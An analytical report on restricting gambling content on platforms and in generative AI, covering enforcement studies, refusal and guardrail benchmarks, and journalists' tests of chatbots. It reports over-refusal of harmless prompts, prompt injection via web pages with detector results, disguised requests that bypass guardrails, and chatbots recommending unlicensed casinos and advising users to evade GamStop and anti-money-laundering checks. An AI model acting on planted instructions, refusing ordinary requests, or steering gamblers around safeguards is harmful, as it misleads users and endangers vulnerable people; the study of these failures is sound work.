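The best evidence on how authors respond to enforcement comes from *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022), which studied 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. A classifier scored comments for violence and incitement. Facebook hid a comment from the default view, without telling its author, if it scored above one threshold. It deleted the comment and warned its author if the score was above a second, higher threshold.

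The researchers compared comments just above and just below each cut-off. Comments on either side are nearly identical, so any difference in what happens next is probably due to Facebook's action. For people with no recent violations, the estimated effects were:

| Change in the author's later behaviour | Deleted with a warning | Hidden silently |
|---|---|---|
| Comments hidden or deleted, next 7 days | −0.12 | +0.01 |
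| Comments hidden or deleted, next 28 days | −0.19 | +0.03 |
| All comments and posts, next 7 days | −4.6 | −0.6 |
| All comments and posts, next 28 days | −2.0 | −0.4 |

Deletion roughly halved further violations in the first week, from about 0.23 per person, and the effect was still present after 28 days. Authors also posted about a third less in the first week, but by the fourth week that effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. On this evidence, deletion deterred people from breaking the rules without driving them off the site. Silent hiding had no statistically significant effects.

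Grüning and Katsaros think the warning explains the difference. That is plausible, but deletion and the warning always came together, so the study cannot separate their effects. Facebook also hid comments at a lower score than it required for deletion, and hiding might have had more effect on worse comments.

Deletion seems to reduce violations even without a warning. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting a comment reduced later violations by other participants, even though Facebook had not notified them. This is probably because they could no longer reply to the deleted comment.

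Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured violations by how often Facebook acted on a person's later comments. Someone who learned to phrase threats so that the classifier missed them would therefore look reformed. Similarly, a streamer warned about gambling could learn to say "spins" instead of "casino" and look reformed too.

The main argument for demoting posts without telling the poster is that notices help people evade the detector. An operator of unlicensed casinos, for example, can post slightly different clips from hundreds of disposable accounts and use each notice to work out what the detector catches. Silent demotion slows this testing, though the operator can still watch the view counts. It also spares the platform millions of disputes over posts that remain online.

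The argument for notifying authors of demotions is that detectors wrongly flag many posts, as the Bluesky test showed. An author who knows about a demotion can appeal, and successful appeals show the platform where its detector fails. Without notice, the mistake stays hidden from everyone, including the people who maintain the detector.

Friedmann (2026) argues in *Great Disappearance Acts* that silent demotion, often called shadow banning, discourages lawful speech and escapes accountability, and that Chinese and EU rules only partly address the problem. Grüning and Katsaros note that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to tell authors when the platforms demote their content.

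Notifying the poster seems the better default for gambling promotion. Most people who break such a rule by accident could correct the post if they knew what was wrong, for instance by removing a bonus code. A notice can name the rule without revealing the score or the detail that triggered the restriction, which limits what an evader learns. Restricting posts without notice is easier to justify for networks of fake accounts, provided that the platform has evidence about the accounts themselves and not just a high score on one clip.

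## How is a restriction built into a generative system?

A restriction on a generative system has to shape what the system writes or stop the answer before anyone sees it, because there is no stock of finished items to remove or demote. Companies can do this at seven layers. The times below are rough.

| Layer | Who controls it | Time to change a rule | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer | Months, because it takes a new model | Content the model can piece together from what remains |
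| Training to refuse or answer safely | Developer | Weeks to months | Harm inside tasks that look harmless |
| Written principles | Developer | Minutes to edit, then as long as training takes | Cases where training did not take hold |
| Instructions from the business | Business that deploys the model | Minutes | Facts the model cannot check, such as a licence |
| Guardrail models | Developer or business | Minutes if they read a policy, otherwise retraining | Categories outside their list |
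| Limits on search and tools | Developer or business | Minutes | What the model already knows |
| Account enforcement | Developer or business | Minutes for one account | The answers that prompted it |

### A topic or a purpose

A chatbot with a ban on the topic of gambling would refuse the requests "write an advert for my online casino", "explain how odds work" and "I can't stop betting". If the ban is meant to protect people from losses they can't afford, at least two of those refusals are mistakes.

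A chatbot could answer the question about odds with an example. If a bookmaker offers decimal odds of 1.90 on each side of a fair coin toss, a winning £1 bet pays back £1.90. The bettor wins half the time, so the average return is 95p, a loss of 5p on every pound staked. Someone who understands this has a better reason to stop betting than someone whose chatbot changed the subject. The third refusal is worse because it turns away the person the rule was meant to protect.

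Under a rule about purpose, the system would not help persuade people to gamble unless a licensed firm is addressing adults, but it would explain gambling or help people stop whenever they ask. The answer to the first request would then depend on the licence, and the other two people would get help. OpenAI applies a similar principle to its own models, which is that no idea is off limits for discussion unless the model is causing significant harm.

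People can lie about their purpose. This hardly matters for the question about odds, because the same honest explanation suits a student, a novelist and a gambler. But a model can't verify that the casino has a licence, so a lie matters a lot when someone requests the advert.

### Filtering what the model learns from

Before training, a developer can run classifiers or word lists over the data and remove whatever they flag. This layer is the slowest to change, and it filters by topic. A filter that removed every page about casinos would also remove addiction guides and probability lessons, which would make the model worse at helping with addiction and teaching probability. It might not even prevent the model from writing casino adverts, because a model that has read thousands of hotel adverts can probably write one for a casino if the user supplies the name and the bonus.

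Filtering also comes too late for models already in circulation. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, report that researchers found hateful material and child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a huge public collection of images and captions. Cleaned versions followed, but developers had already trained widely used models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, on the earlier ones.

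### Training a model to refuse

Developers next train the model on examples of good and bad answers and reward it for producing the good ones. This builds the restriction into the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. If the examples are crude, the model may learn to refuse anything that resembles a forbidden request.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of error in 21 models with downloadable weights. One of their test sets, OR-Bench, includes harmless prompts that look risky. Another AI model judged the answers. These five models show the range:

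| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across all 21 models, the two error rates had almost no correlation (−0.03), so a developer can't assume that a model that refuses a lot is safe. Qwen's results suggest that low rates of both errors are possible. Llama-3-8B refused to help someone create a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech, and refused to respond to a person who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

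These prompts are harder than the ones users typically send, so the rates overstate how often a typical user is wrongly refused. Llama-3-8B refused 2.8% of a set of harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia. The models are also small or fairly old. Two AI judges agreed closely on refusals but much less on which answers were harmful, so the right-hand column is less certain.

Newer and larger models can still refuse harmless questions because of their topic. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology prompts, including 12 harmless ones, each asked five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused the harmless prompts 91.7% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them 41.7% of the time. Twelve prompts are too few for a reliable rate across biology. But Opus 4.7 also refused every time on the prompts not classed as harmless, so its refusals barely separated harmless questions from the rest. A model trained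 in the same way to restrict gambling content would probably refuse both the student who asks about odds and the casino owner.

A developer can reduce this problem by training the model to give safe completions instead of simply complying or refusing. If a user writes "I can't stop betting", the model might discuss what triggers the urge, explain how self-exclusion works and offer a helpline, but decline to suggest a system for winning the money back.

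### Harmful text inside a harmless task

Refusal training mostly concerns what the user asks the model to do, but the material the user supplies can be harmful even when the task is ordinary. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,357 harmful texts written by an AI model without safety training and combined each with nine everyday tasks. They gave every combination to nine models and used OpenAI's moderation classifier to label the answers.

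On average, the models gave a harmful answer 51.2% of the time when translating, 40.0% when summarising and 31.9% when polishing the text, but only 7.1% when writing new posts on the same topic. Newer models were not reliably more cautious. Across the nine tasks, GPT-5.2 averaged 35.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 38.9%, compared with 21.7% for the older GPT-4 Turbo and 4.3% for Llama 3. In a smaller test with hateful texts, telling the models to check the material for safety before translating it substantially reduced harmful answers.

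The 51.2% result for translation partly reflects the method, because the same classifier selected the harmful texts and judged the answers. It will usually flag a faithful translation of a text it has already flagged, so the figure roughly measures how often models translated the texts instead of refusing.

Views differ on whether the models should have agreed. Chu and colleagues compare them with professional translators, whose code of ethics requires refusing material that could harm the public. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI's 2025 rules let a model transform restricted material that a user supplies, such as hazardous information, but never sexual content involving minors.

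Purpose also seems the better guide for translation requests. A moderator who receives a threat in a language she can't read needs a translation, and so does a gambler trying to understand a foreign casino's withdrawal terms. Translating the casino's advert for publication in a country that bans it is closer to writing the advert.

### A list of prohibitions or explained principles

Developers have to decide which answers to reward, and some now publish the document that guides those decisions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replaced its document in January 2026. The Decoder describes the old version as basically a list of separate principles and reports that Anthropic uses the new one to create synthetic training data.

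Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, sets seven absolute prohibitions, called hard constraints. They include helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties and generating child sexual abuse material. For everything else, including gambling content, Claude should consider factors such as how likely and how severe a harm is, whether the person at risk consented, and how vulnerable they may be. It should weigh these against benefits, including education, creative work and people's right to make their own choices.

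Imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message can help with this weighing. If they all ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed, most are curious or worried about safety, so Claude should tell them what not to combine. If they ask for detailed instructions for making the gas, Claude should be more hesitant. The exercise clearly favours answering "explain how odds work". The result is less clear for the casino advert, because the 1,000 users would include licensed firms, marketing students and operators of illegal sites.

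Explained principles can cover cases nobody foresaw, which is also the main advantage of broad standards. Askell and Carlsmith also worry about what a rigid rule teaches a model. If a model is trained to always recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic, even when this doesn't serve the person, it could come to treat protecting itself as more important than helping. They present this as Anthropic's current understanding and support it with an illustration rather than data, but the example fits gambling well. A helpline number is a good response to most people who write "I can't stop betting", but a poor one for a man who already sees a counsellor and wants to know how to tell his wife about the debt. Under the constitution, unhelpfulness also has downsides and isn't automatically safe.

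The case for a list resembles the case for narrow rules in a content policy. Anthropic concedes in *Claude’s new constitution*, its announcement of the change, that specific rules can make a model more predictable, transparent and testable. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI adds that published rules help outsiders tell mistakes from intended behaviour and give them something definite to criticise. OpenAI also argues that more intelligent models will still need rules, because intelligence doesn't determine which values a model should favour when they conflict.

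In one of OpenAI's examples, which is close to the casino advert, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer provides the plan, and the disapproved one starts by asking the user to justify the business ethically. A casino owner could reasonably guess from this how the model should treat a request for a business plan, but could read all of Claude's constitution and still be unsure.

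In practice, each company uses some of both. OpenAI combines fixed rules with defaults that users can change and with lists of factors to weigh in grey areas. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, quoted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, notes that many parts of Claude's constitution offer broad principles, but its definitions, examples and ranked priorities still give concrete guidance.

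A mixture of lists and principles also seems right for gambling. A list can cover licences, ages and countries, but the difference between explaining a bet and encouraging one is better covered by a principle with examples. Neither guarantees that a model will behave as intended. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow its document, partly because training lags behind the text and can't cover every situation.

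### Instructions from the business

Businesses that build on a model usually write a system prompt, a set of instructions given to the model before each conversation, and model developers write them for their own chatbots too. A system prompt can change within minutes. Lawfare points out that Anthropic publishes its own while other developers keep theirs private. Users may therefore not know which rule applies to them or when it changed.

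Claude's constitution lets a business narrow what the model will discuss without giving a reason, as long as a legitimate business could plausibly have one. For example, an airline might instruct its chatbot not to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers don't take its remarks as a forecast of delays. A children's homework service could likewise ban gambling promotion, which would be better than banning the whole topic because odds appear in maths homework.

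Some protections for users remain whatever the business instructs. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. It should not manipulate them against their interests, for instance by creating false urgency. It should give basic safety information if someone's life is at risk. A licensed casino could have Claude promote its games, but it could not have Claude falsely tell a losing customer that a bonus is about to expire.

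These protections do less for someone who can't stop betting. If that person writes to a software company's support chatbot that has instructions to avoid the topic of gambling, the chatbot is guaranteed only to say that it can't help with this here. It must provide information about emergency services only if there is a risk to life. A business that wants the chatbot to offer a helpline has to say so in its instructions.

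The business can also supply facts that the model lacks. According to the constitution, Claude typically can't verify what people say about themselves, although an unverified reason can still make an innocent explanation more plausible. If someone claims to own a licensed casino, the model can only judge whether the claim is believable. But an advertising agency that has checked its clients' licences can tell the model which clients are allowed to have gambling adverts.

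### Checking the request and the answer

Waibl and colleagues tested how well guardrail models handle clear cases, comparing specialised guardrails with general-purpose models asked to act as checkers. They used 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless prompts to test how well the models check requests, and 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless pairs of prompts and replies to test how well they check answers. The table shows some of the best performers.

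| Checker | Checks | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged | Delay (seconds) | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (specialised) | Requests | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b (general) | Requests | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.06 |
| Ministral 3B (general) | Requests | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 | $0.03 |
| Ministral 3B (general) | Answers | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 | $0.01 |
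| Qwen3Guard 8B (specialised) | Answers | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | $0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 (general) | Answers | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | $0.95 |

The leading specialised and general systems did not differ significantly in how much harm they caught, so speed and cost are better reasons to choose between them. At these prices, checking a million requests and a million answers with Qwen3Guard would cost about $215, while checking a million answers alone with GPT-5.2 would cost about $950. Qwen3Guard would be cheaper still if it processed many items at once.

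Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged none of 300 harmless prompts, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 wrong flags in a million harmless requests. The test also left out borderline requests, such as "write an advert for my online casino".

Waibl and colleagues also found that a checker can have an unfair advantage. In an early run, a small Mistral model scored about 97%, well ahead of every other system. Another Mistral model had written some of the test prompts, and the team suspected that the checker was picking up on that model's style. After a different model reworded those prompts, the checker's score fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much. A company that tests a guardrail on prompts from the same family of models could overestimate its performance in the same way.

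People can bypass these safeguards. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 95.3% of disguised harmful requests, but it also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests with a similar form. General-purpose models had a median false-alarm rate of 14.2% on this task, compared with 50.4% for the specialised detectors, but they took longer.

Since the test had no gambling category, a guardrail with the same list of categories might allow all three requests. The operator would need a classifier that can apply a gambling policy. Checking the answer is especially useful for the question about odds, because the same request can produce either a maths lesson or a list of tonight's best bets. Singh and colleagues' model processes the request, an attached image and the answer together, so it could identify "write a caption for this" as a request for a casino advert if the image shows the casino's logo.

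Adding layers stops more harmful content but also blocks more harmless requests. Suppose the main model wrongly writes 10% of the adverts it should refuse, and the guardrail misses 5% of those. If their errors are independent, 0.5% get through. In practice the share will probably be higher, because both models may well fail on the same adverts. If the model, the request check and the answer check each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, together they could block almost 3%, and the user may never learn which layer was responsible.

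### Search results, tools and accounts

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat material its developer never chose. The company running it can limit searches to approved sites, remove blocked pages before the model reads them, or put a national helpline at the top of the results for "I can't stop betting". The company can update a list of blocked sites in minutes, but a new casino site won't be on the list until someone adds it. Filtering searches also doesn't stop the model from naming casinos it learned about in training.

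Web pages can contain instructions aimed at chatbots. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to treat such instructions as information, not as commands, so a casino's page should not be able to make Claude recommend the casino. Detectors can help enforce this. In Waibl and colleagues' test, a specialised detector called PIGuard caught 92.1% of planted instructions and flagged 0.3% of harmless texts. No general-purpose model caught more than 69.2%, although the team had asked those models to look for harm, not planted instructions.

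A generative system that can use tools needs tighter limits than one that only produces text. A chatbot with access to a payment card, for example, could place a bet as well as discuss one. The surest restriction is to give it no way to pay a gambling site, since that works whatever the model outputs.

Account enforcement responds to patterns that checking one message can't reveal. A single casino advert might come from a student, but 500 adverts for 40 casino brands probably come from a business. The provider can warn the customer, limit the service or close the account. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that OpenAI may restrict or revoke access for developers who break its policies. By the time a provider acts, the adverts already exist, and the customer can try another provider. Enforcement also needs to distinguish people promoting gambling from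 people struggling with it. Someone who writes about their betting every night will often trigger a gambling detector, and closing their account would take away a source of help.

### When anyone can download the model

Some developers publish a model's weights so that people can run it on their own computers. The developer's data filtering and training still affect such a model, though others can weaken that effect by training it further. Every other layer depends on the person running the model, who writes the instructions, decides whether to use a guardrail, chooses the tools and needs no account. A new rule also doesn't change copies that people have already downloaded.

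Giakoumoglou and colleagues measured how much restriction remains in five downloadable image models when the external filters are off. They had a language model rewrite captions from news photographs as requests for five kinds of harmful picture, then gave both the original and rewritten captions to the image models. Eight people judged a sample of 1,500 images, 250 for each kind of prompt, and at least four of them rated each image.

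| Harmful content requested | Images with any such content | Images where it was moderate or extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Gore | 89.2% | 85.2% |
| Sexually explicit | 47.6% | 38.4% |
| Hate speech | 46.0% | 27.6% |
| Harmful stereotypes | 43.6% | 32.0% |
| Self-harm | 34.5% | 22.9% |

At least 96% of the images from the original captions were safe in every category, so the models rarely produced harmful images without being asked to. The results don't show how often a commercial image service would produce them, because such a service can keep its filters on. All eight raters had a Greek cultural background, which matters more when rating stereotypes and hate speech than when rating gore.

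Two of the five models were community versions that their makers advertised as able to produce explicit images, but they were not consistently worse than the standard models. On hate-speech prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced problematic images 70% of the time, compared with 32% and 36% for the community versions. The standard models' training had evidently not prevented such images.

Once someone posts a picture from a downloaded model, a platform has to judge it without seeing the prompt. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested moderation tools from OpenAI and Amazon on the same images:

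| Content | OpenAI precision | OpenAI recall | Amazon precision | Amazon recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 98% | 30% | 65% | 71% |
| Violence | 93% | 69% | 94% | 63% |
| Self-harm | 93% | 15% | 18% | 65% |
| Hate speech | 4% | 4% | 100% | 7% |

Lowering a threshold can narrow some of these gaps but not others. OpenAI's tool generally gave self-harm images higher scores than other images, so a lower threshold would catch many more of them. The tool had no specific category for hate speech, and it did no better than guessing on those images at any threshold. A platform that relied on such a tool to find casino adverts would face the same problem, because changing the threshold can't make the tool detect a category it wasn't built for.

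## Do gambling restrictions hold in practice?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish general rules for using their AI models, but only OpenAI's mention gambling. The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that took effect on 20 November forbids "real money gambling". It doesn't define the phrase or mention licences or countries, so a lawful British bookmaker seems to face the same ban as an illegal casino. A separate clause forbids promoting age-restricted services to minors.

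OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026), which govern shopping in ChatGPT, exclude services that let people wager "money or items of value", including online casinos and sportsbooks. But the policies apply only to merchants and product listings, so they don't cover a casino that ChatGPT names in an ordinary answer.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids breaking the law in the user's own jurisdiction but doesn't exclude any industry as a whole, so a licensed casino could have Claude write an advert that was lawful and not deceptive or manipulative. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also bans content that facilitates illegal activity. One example is instructions for accessing "illegal or regulated" goods or services, which, read literally, could include a licensed bookmaker. Google probably didn't intend that, since its advertising policy accepts gambling adverts that follow local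 law. Meta's gambling rule, described earlier, covers adverts but not the answers of its chatbot, Meta AI.

On a plain reading, the rules treat four activities as follows:

| Rule | Explaining odds | Recommending a casino | Advertising a casino | Placing a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, general use | Apparently allowed | Unclear | Probably banned | Banned |
| OpenAI, shopping | Not covered | Banned in listings | Banned in listings | Banned through listings |
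| Anthropic | Allowed | Depends on local law | Depends on local law | Depends on local law |
| Google, generative AI | Allowed | Depends on local law | Depends on local law | Depends on local law |
| Google and Meta, advertising | Not covered | Not covered | Allowed on conditions | Not covered |

OpenAI's ban applies most clearly to placing bets. *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) extends the company's usage policies to ChatGPT agent, which can operate websites for users, and limits the agent to adults.

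These general policies apply to the people who use a model. They prohibit users from gambling through ChatGPT but do not specify whether ChatGPT should name a casino on request. Whether it does depends on its training and other safeguards, so a published ban is weak evidence of how a chatbot will behave.

### Seven chatbots in ten countries

*AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) describes a test run in early 2026 by reporters from Investigate Europe, a group of investigative journalists. For two weeks, they questioned ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Grok, Meta AI, Claude and Le Chat, using national-language versions in ten European countries. Among other things, they asked for casinos with the biggest bonuses and for sites that don't require proof of age.

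In three quarters of replies, the seven chatbots recommended gambling sites not licensed in Europe. All of them did so when reporters asked for the "top 10 online casinos not on Gamstop in the UK". GamStop is Britain's self-exclusion scheme, which lets people block themselves from every licensed gambling site, so someone who wants a casino outside it may be trying to get around their own decision to stop gambling. Claude was the most likely to avoid naming unlicensed operators.

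Reporters also got illegal sites when they asked simpler questions, such as which casinos had the best bonuses and fast payouts. In Greece, ChatGPT promoted ten casinos, all on the Greek regulator's blacklist.

eWeek's *AI Chatbots Point Users to Illegal Gambling Sites, Investigation Finds* (2026) summarises a British test by the Guardian and Investigate Europe. Given six prompts about unlicensed casinos, ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI all recommended illegal operators. Some also gave advice on avoiding checks meant to stop money laundering or identify people gambling beyond their means. Meta AI called one such check "a bit of a buzzkill". Only two chatbots mentioned support services for addiction. Investigate Europe took part in both this test and the European one, so the British results aren't independent confirmation of the European results.

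OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT to refuse requests that facilitate illicit behaviour, and that ChatGPT had done so "in this case" and offered lawful alternatives. That may be true of some answers, but not of the one that listed the ten blacklisted Greek casinos. Microsoft said Copilot draws on various websites and has several layers of protection, including automated checks and human review. In France, Copilot warned of fraud and declined to "encourage their use", but still listed ten casinos without identity checks.

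The three-quarters figure doesn't show how often an ordinary question leads to an illegal casino, because some of the prompts asked for sites that avoid a safeguard. Suppose four of six prompts asked for such sites and produced unlicensed ones 90% of the time, while two neutral prompts did so 45% of the time. The average would be 75%, even though most answers to the neutral prompts would be acceptable. The article doesn't state how many prompts the reporters used or how often they repeated them.

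The GamStop result is more robust. If each of the seven chatbots named such sites only 65% of the time, the chance of all seven doing so when asked once would be less than 5%. The overall figure could even be too low, because a casino licensed in Malta but not in Germany is "licensed in Europe" yet may be illegal for a German user.

Companies update chatbots often, so they may have fixed some of these failures since March. But a Dutch test reported in October found similar ones. *Dutch Study Finds All 10 AI Assistants Named Unlicensed Casinos* (Tupikova, 2026) describes nine questions put to ten assistants. Every assistant named at least one casino without a Dutch licence, and three listed such casinos as legal. *New study finds AI assistants wrongly label unlicensed casinos as KSA-approved* (Evans, 2026) reports that assistants falsely claimed the Dutch regulator had approved unlicensed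 casinos.

The organisation behind the Dutch test certifies affiliates, the websites that earn money by referring players to casinos. Chatbots compete with those websites, so the organisation has a commercial reason to publicise chatbots' mistakes. An assistant also fails the test if it names an unlicensed casino in any of nine answers, so one that did so on only 20% of questions would fail 87% of the time.

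### Where the recommendations come from

Paulo Dimas, who heads the Center for Responsible AI in Portugal, blames training data. He told Investigate Europe that illegal operators flood the internet with promotional pages and that models learn the marketing language of illegal gambling "as a primary dialect". Some of the answers do read like adverts. Meta AI, for instance, called casinos without identity checks the "Holy Grail!"

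However, a chatbot could give the same answer after reading such pages in a web search. The source matters because search results are much quicker to fix than training data. Testers could identify the source by asking the same questions with search on and off.

Illegal operators produce plenty of material. Britain's Gambling Commission reported 7.8 million illegal gambling URLs in six months, according to Halvorsen's *UKGC* (2026). Some of the pages look authoritative. *Casino Sites Hijack Gambling Harm Experts' Identities* (2026) describes 28 websites that promoted unlicensed casinos using the names and photographs of at least six British academics who study gambling harm. A search system that favours pages with expert authors might rank these highly. Anthropic forbids its customers to plant misleading material for AI systems to find, but a casino can create such pages with another company's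 model.

The Greek answer also suggests that ChatGPT didn't check its recommendations against the regulator's list, since a check would have removed all ten. OpenAI's written ban on "real money gambling" would prohibit recommending any bookmaker if applied strictly, and it provides no way to tell a licensed bookmaker from an illegal one if applied loosely.

Chatbots can fail to account for local gambling laws even when those laws are clear. *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) found that all the leading providers' chatbots gave direct links to prediction markets where users could bet on elections. Such bets are a criminal misdemeanour in Texas and illegal in 31 other states.

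### How a licence lookup would work

A company could add a check that runs after the model drafts an answer and before the user sees it:

1. A classifier detects that the draft names or links to a gambling service.
2. The system estimates the user's country and checks whether the account belongs to an adult.
3. Software finds the web address of each service and searches that country's licence register for it.
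4. The system deletes any service without a current licence for the product on offer, since permission to take sports bets may not cover casino games.
5. If the register is unavailable or the country is uncertain, the answer names no services and links to the register instead.

Suppose an adult in Leeds asks which casino pays out fastest, and the draft answer lists five. Three have licensed web addresses, one uses a licensed brand's name at an unfamiliar address, and one isn't in the register. The user sees only the three with licensed addresses. In Britain, this would also exclude casinos outside GamStop, the self-exclusion scheme, because licensed firms have to take part in it.

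Checking a casino's web address against the register, as well as its name, matters because fraudsters copy brands. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test by the company Podqi using shopping questions about 151 brands. Risky sites, including some that impersonated real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. A lookup that matched only names would approve a cloned casino, while one that matched only addresses would reject a licensed casino that had just moved to a new address, until the register was updated.

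Even a small error rate matters when an answer lists many casinos. If the lookup wrongly approved 2% of unlicensed casinos, there would be an 18% chance that it approved at least one in a draft that listed ten. For users who disguise their location, the lookup would check the wrong country's register.

Prediction markets that hold only a financial licence are harder to check. A lookup that searched only gambling registers would remove them even where they are lawful, but one that also accepted financial licences would approve an election bet in Texas. Someone has to decide which register counts for each product and place.

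A lookup also doesn't catch harmful advice that names no casino. Investigate Europe's reporters got chatbots to explain how software could give them access to unlicensed sites. An answer could also praise casinos registered in Curaçao without naming any. For these cases, the operator needs a rule about purpose, such as one against helping people get around gambling safeguards.

The register can't show whether the user has signed up to GamStop, either. An AI company could ask to check, but it would have to identify the user and learn something very private. It would be simpler to treat any request for casinos "not on GamStop" as a possible sign of a gambling problem and offer help.

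### When a user mentions a gambling problem

Some reports warn that repeated betting questions weaken a chatbot's response to signs of addiction. The claim comes from a journalist's experiment, not a controlled study. Jon Reed of the technology site CNET asked chatbots for sports betting advice, then asked a question that mentioned a gambling problem, then asked for betting advice again. Freeman News' *CNET* (2025) reports that both ChatGPT and Gemini gave betting tips without acknowledging the problem.

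Yumei He, who teaches management science at Tulane University, told CNET that the models "likely" gave more weight to the betting prompt, so that its repeated words diluted the mention of a gambling problem. She was interpreting Reed's result and had not tested this explanation herself.

The treatment provider Birches Health presents Reed's experiment alongside a South Korean study, which can make the claim seem better supported than it is. Researchers in that study gave four models $100 each in a simulated slot machine game and measured how recklessly the models bet. They didn't test how a model responds to a person with a gambling problem.

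He's explanation is plausible, but Reed's experiment can't confirm it. The chatbots might have given the same tips to someone who mentioned a gambling problem and then asked about betting for the first time. The conversation's length could also matter more than its subject, since Birches Health reports that OpenAI has warned that safeguards work better in short exchanges. A proper test would mention the gambling problem after 0, 1, 5 and 20 betting questions, and after equally long conversations about cookery. If tips became more common only after the betting conversations, that would support He's explanation.

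Better evidence exists for mental health in general. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used simulated users to test chatbots over whole conversations, and concluded that harm builds up across a conversation, so filters that check single responses largely miss it. Gambling could easily follow the same pattern, because a tip on tonight's match looks harmless unless the filter also takes into account what the user disclosed ten messages earlier. One remedy would be to store a warning flag when a user mentions a gambling problem and apply it to every later answer, however many betting questions follow.

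Chatbots can also handle a single message badly. In *Can Large Language Models address problem gambling?*, 23 treatment professionals compared GPT-4o's and Llama 3.1's answers to nine prompts based on a standard problem-gambling questionnaire. Some answers encouraged further gambling, and the professionals found some too long or easy to misread. Llama got more votes on seven of the nine prompts, but two equally good models would split the prompts at least that unevenly about 18% of the time. Both models are now old. The professionals chose between two answers, so their votes don't show whether either was good enough for someone in trouble.

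### Advertising bans in Britain and Australia

An advert in a feed can reach someone who is trying to stop gambling, whereas a chatbot recommends casinos mostly to people who ask about them. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (September 2026) called for a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising in Britain, with a transition period and "sensible exemptions". The committee cites estimates that 1.0 to 1.5 million adults in Great Britain have a gambling problem, and argues that the industry depends heavily on a small number of high-spending customers. It expects a ban to reduce gambling and accepts that the industry would shrink.

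The committee singles out content marketing, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary posts and appeals strongly to children. A ban would have to cover this material as well as labelled adverts to work in feeds, since paid partners posted nearly all the promotions that DiGravio and Horowitz found.

The UK government rejected the ban on gambling adverts in November. Its reasons included that a ban would not target the people most at risk and could make licensed operators harder to tell from illegal ones, according to Bjoerck's *UK rejects Lords’ call for gambling ad ban* (2026). But the government agreed to seek a change to the Gambling Act 2005, which limits ministers' powers over online gambling adverts. In February, it had announced plans to bring all AI chatbots under online safety law, according to DW's *UK targets all AI chatbots after Grok uproar* (2026).

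Australia's policy falls between a ban and the British position. From January 2027 it will restrict gambling adverts on television and radio, as well as celebrity endorsements. AdNews' *An expected surge in gambling ad spend on social media hasn't arrived* (2026) reports that social media platforms will be able to show gambling adverts only to users who have verified that they are over 18 and who can opt out.

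The age check should protect children if it works, but the opt-out depends on people with gambling problems finding and using a setting, which few users do on most platforms. Showing the adverts only to adults who opt in would protect more people with gambling problems, but it would cost bookmakers more.

TikTok told AdNews that it permits only paid gambling adverts, aims them at adults, limits how often each person sees them and lets users opt out. It said it bans gambling posts by users, but such posts still got through in DiGravio and Horowitz's American test.

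By June 2026, gambling advertising had not moved from broadcasters to social media, although some critics had expected social media's lighter rules to cause such a shift. Gambling accounted for less than 1% of social media advertising spending in Australia in the first quarter. But gambling companies had little reason to move their money while they could still advertise freely on television, and the figures may leave out payments to influencers. They are therefore weak evidence of what will happen after January.

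### Would a ban send gamblers to illegal sites?

Gambling companies commonly argue that restricting advertising would lead more customers to illegal sites. Licensed firms use advertising to make their names familiar, and without it a new customer might choose whatever site appears first in a search. The chatbot tests lend this some support, because a person who asks a chatbot for a casino may well be directed to an illegal one. The House of Lords Liaison Committee instead emphasises that people who see less advertising gamble less.

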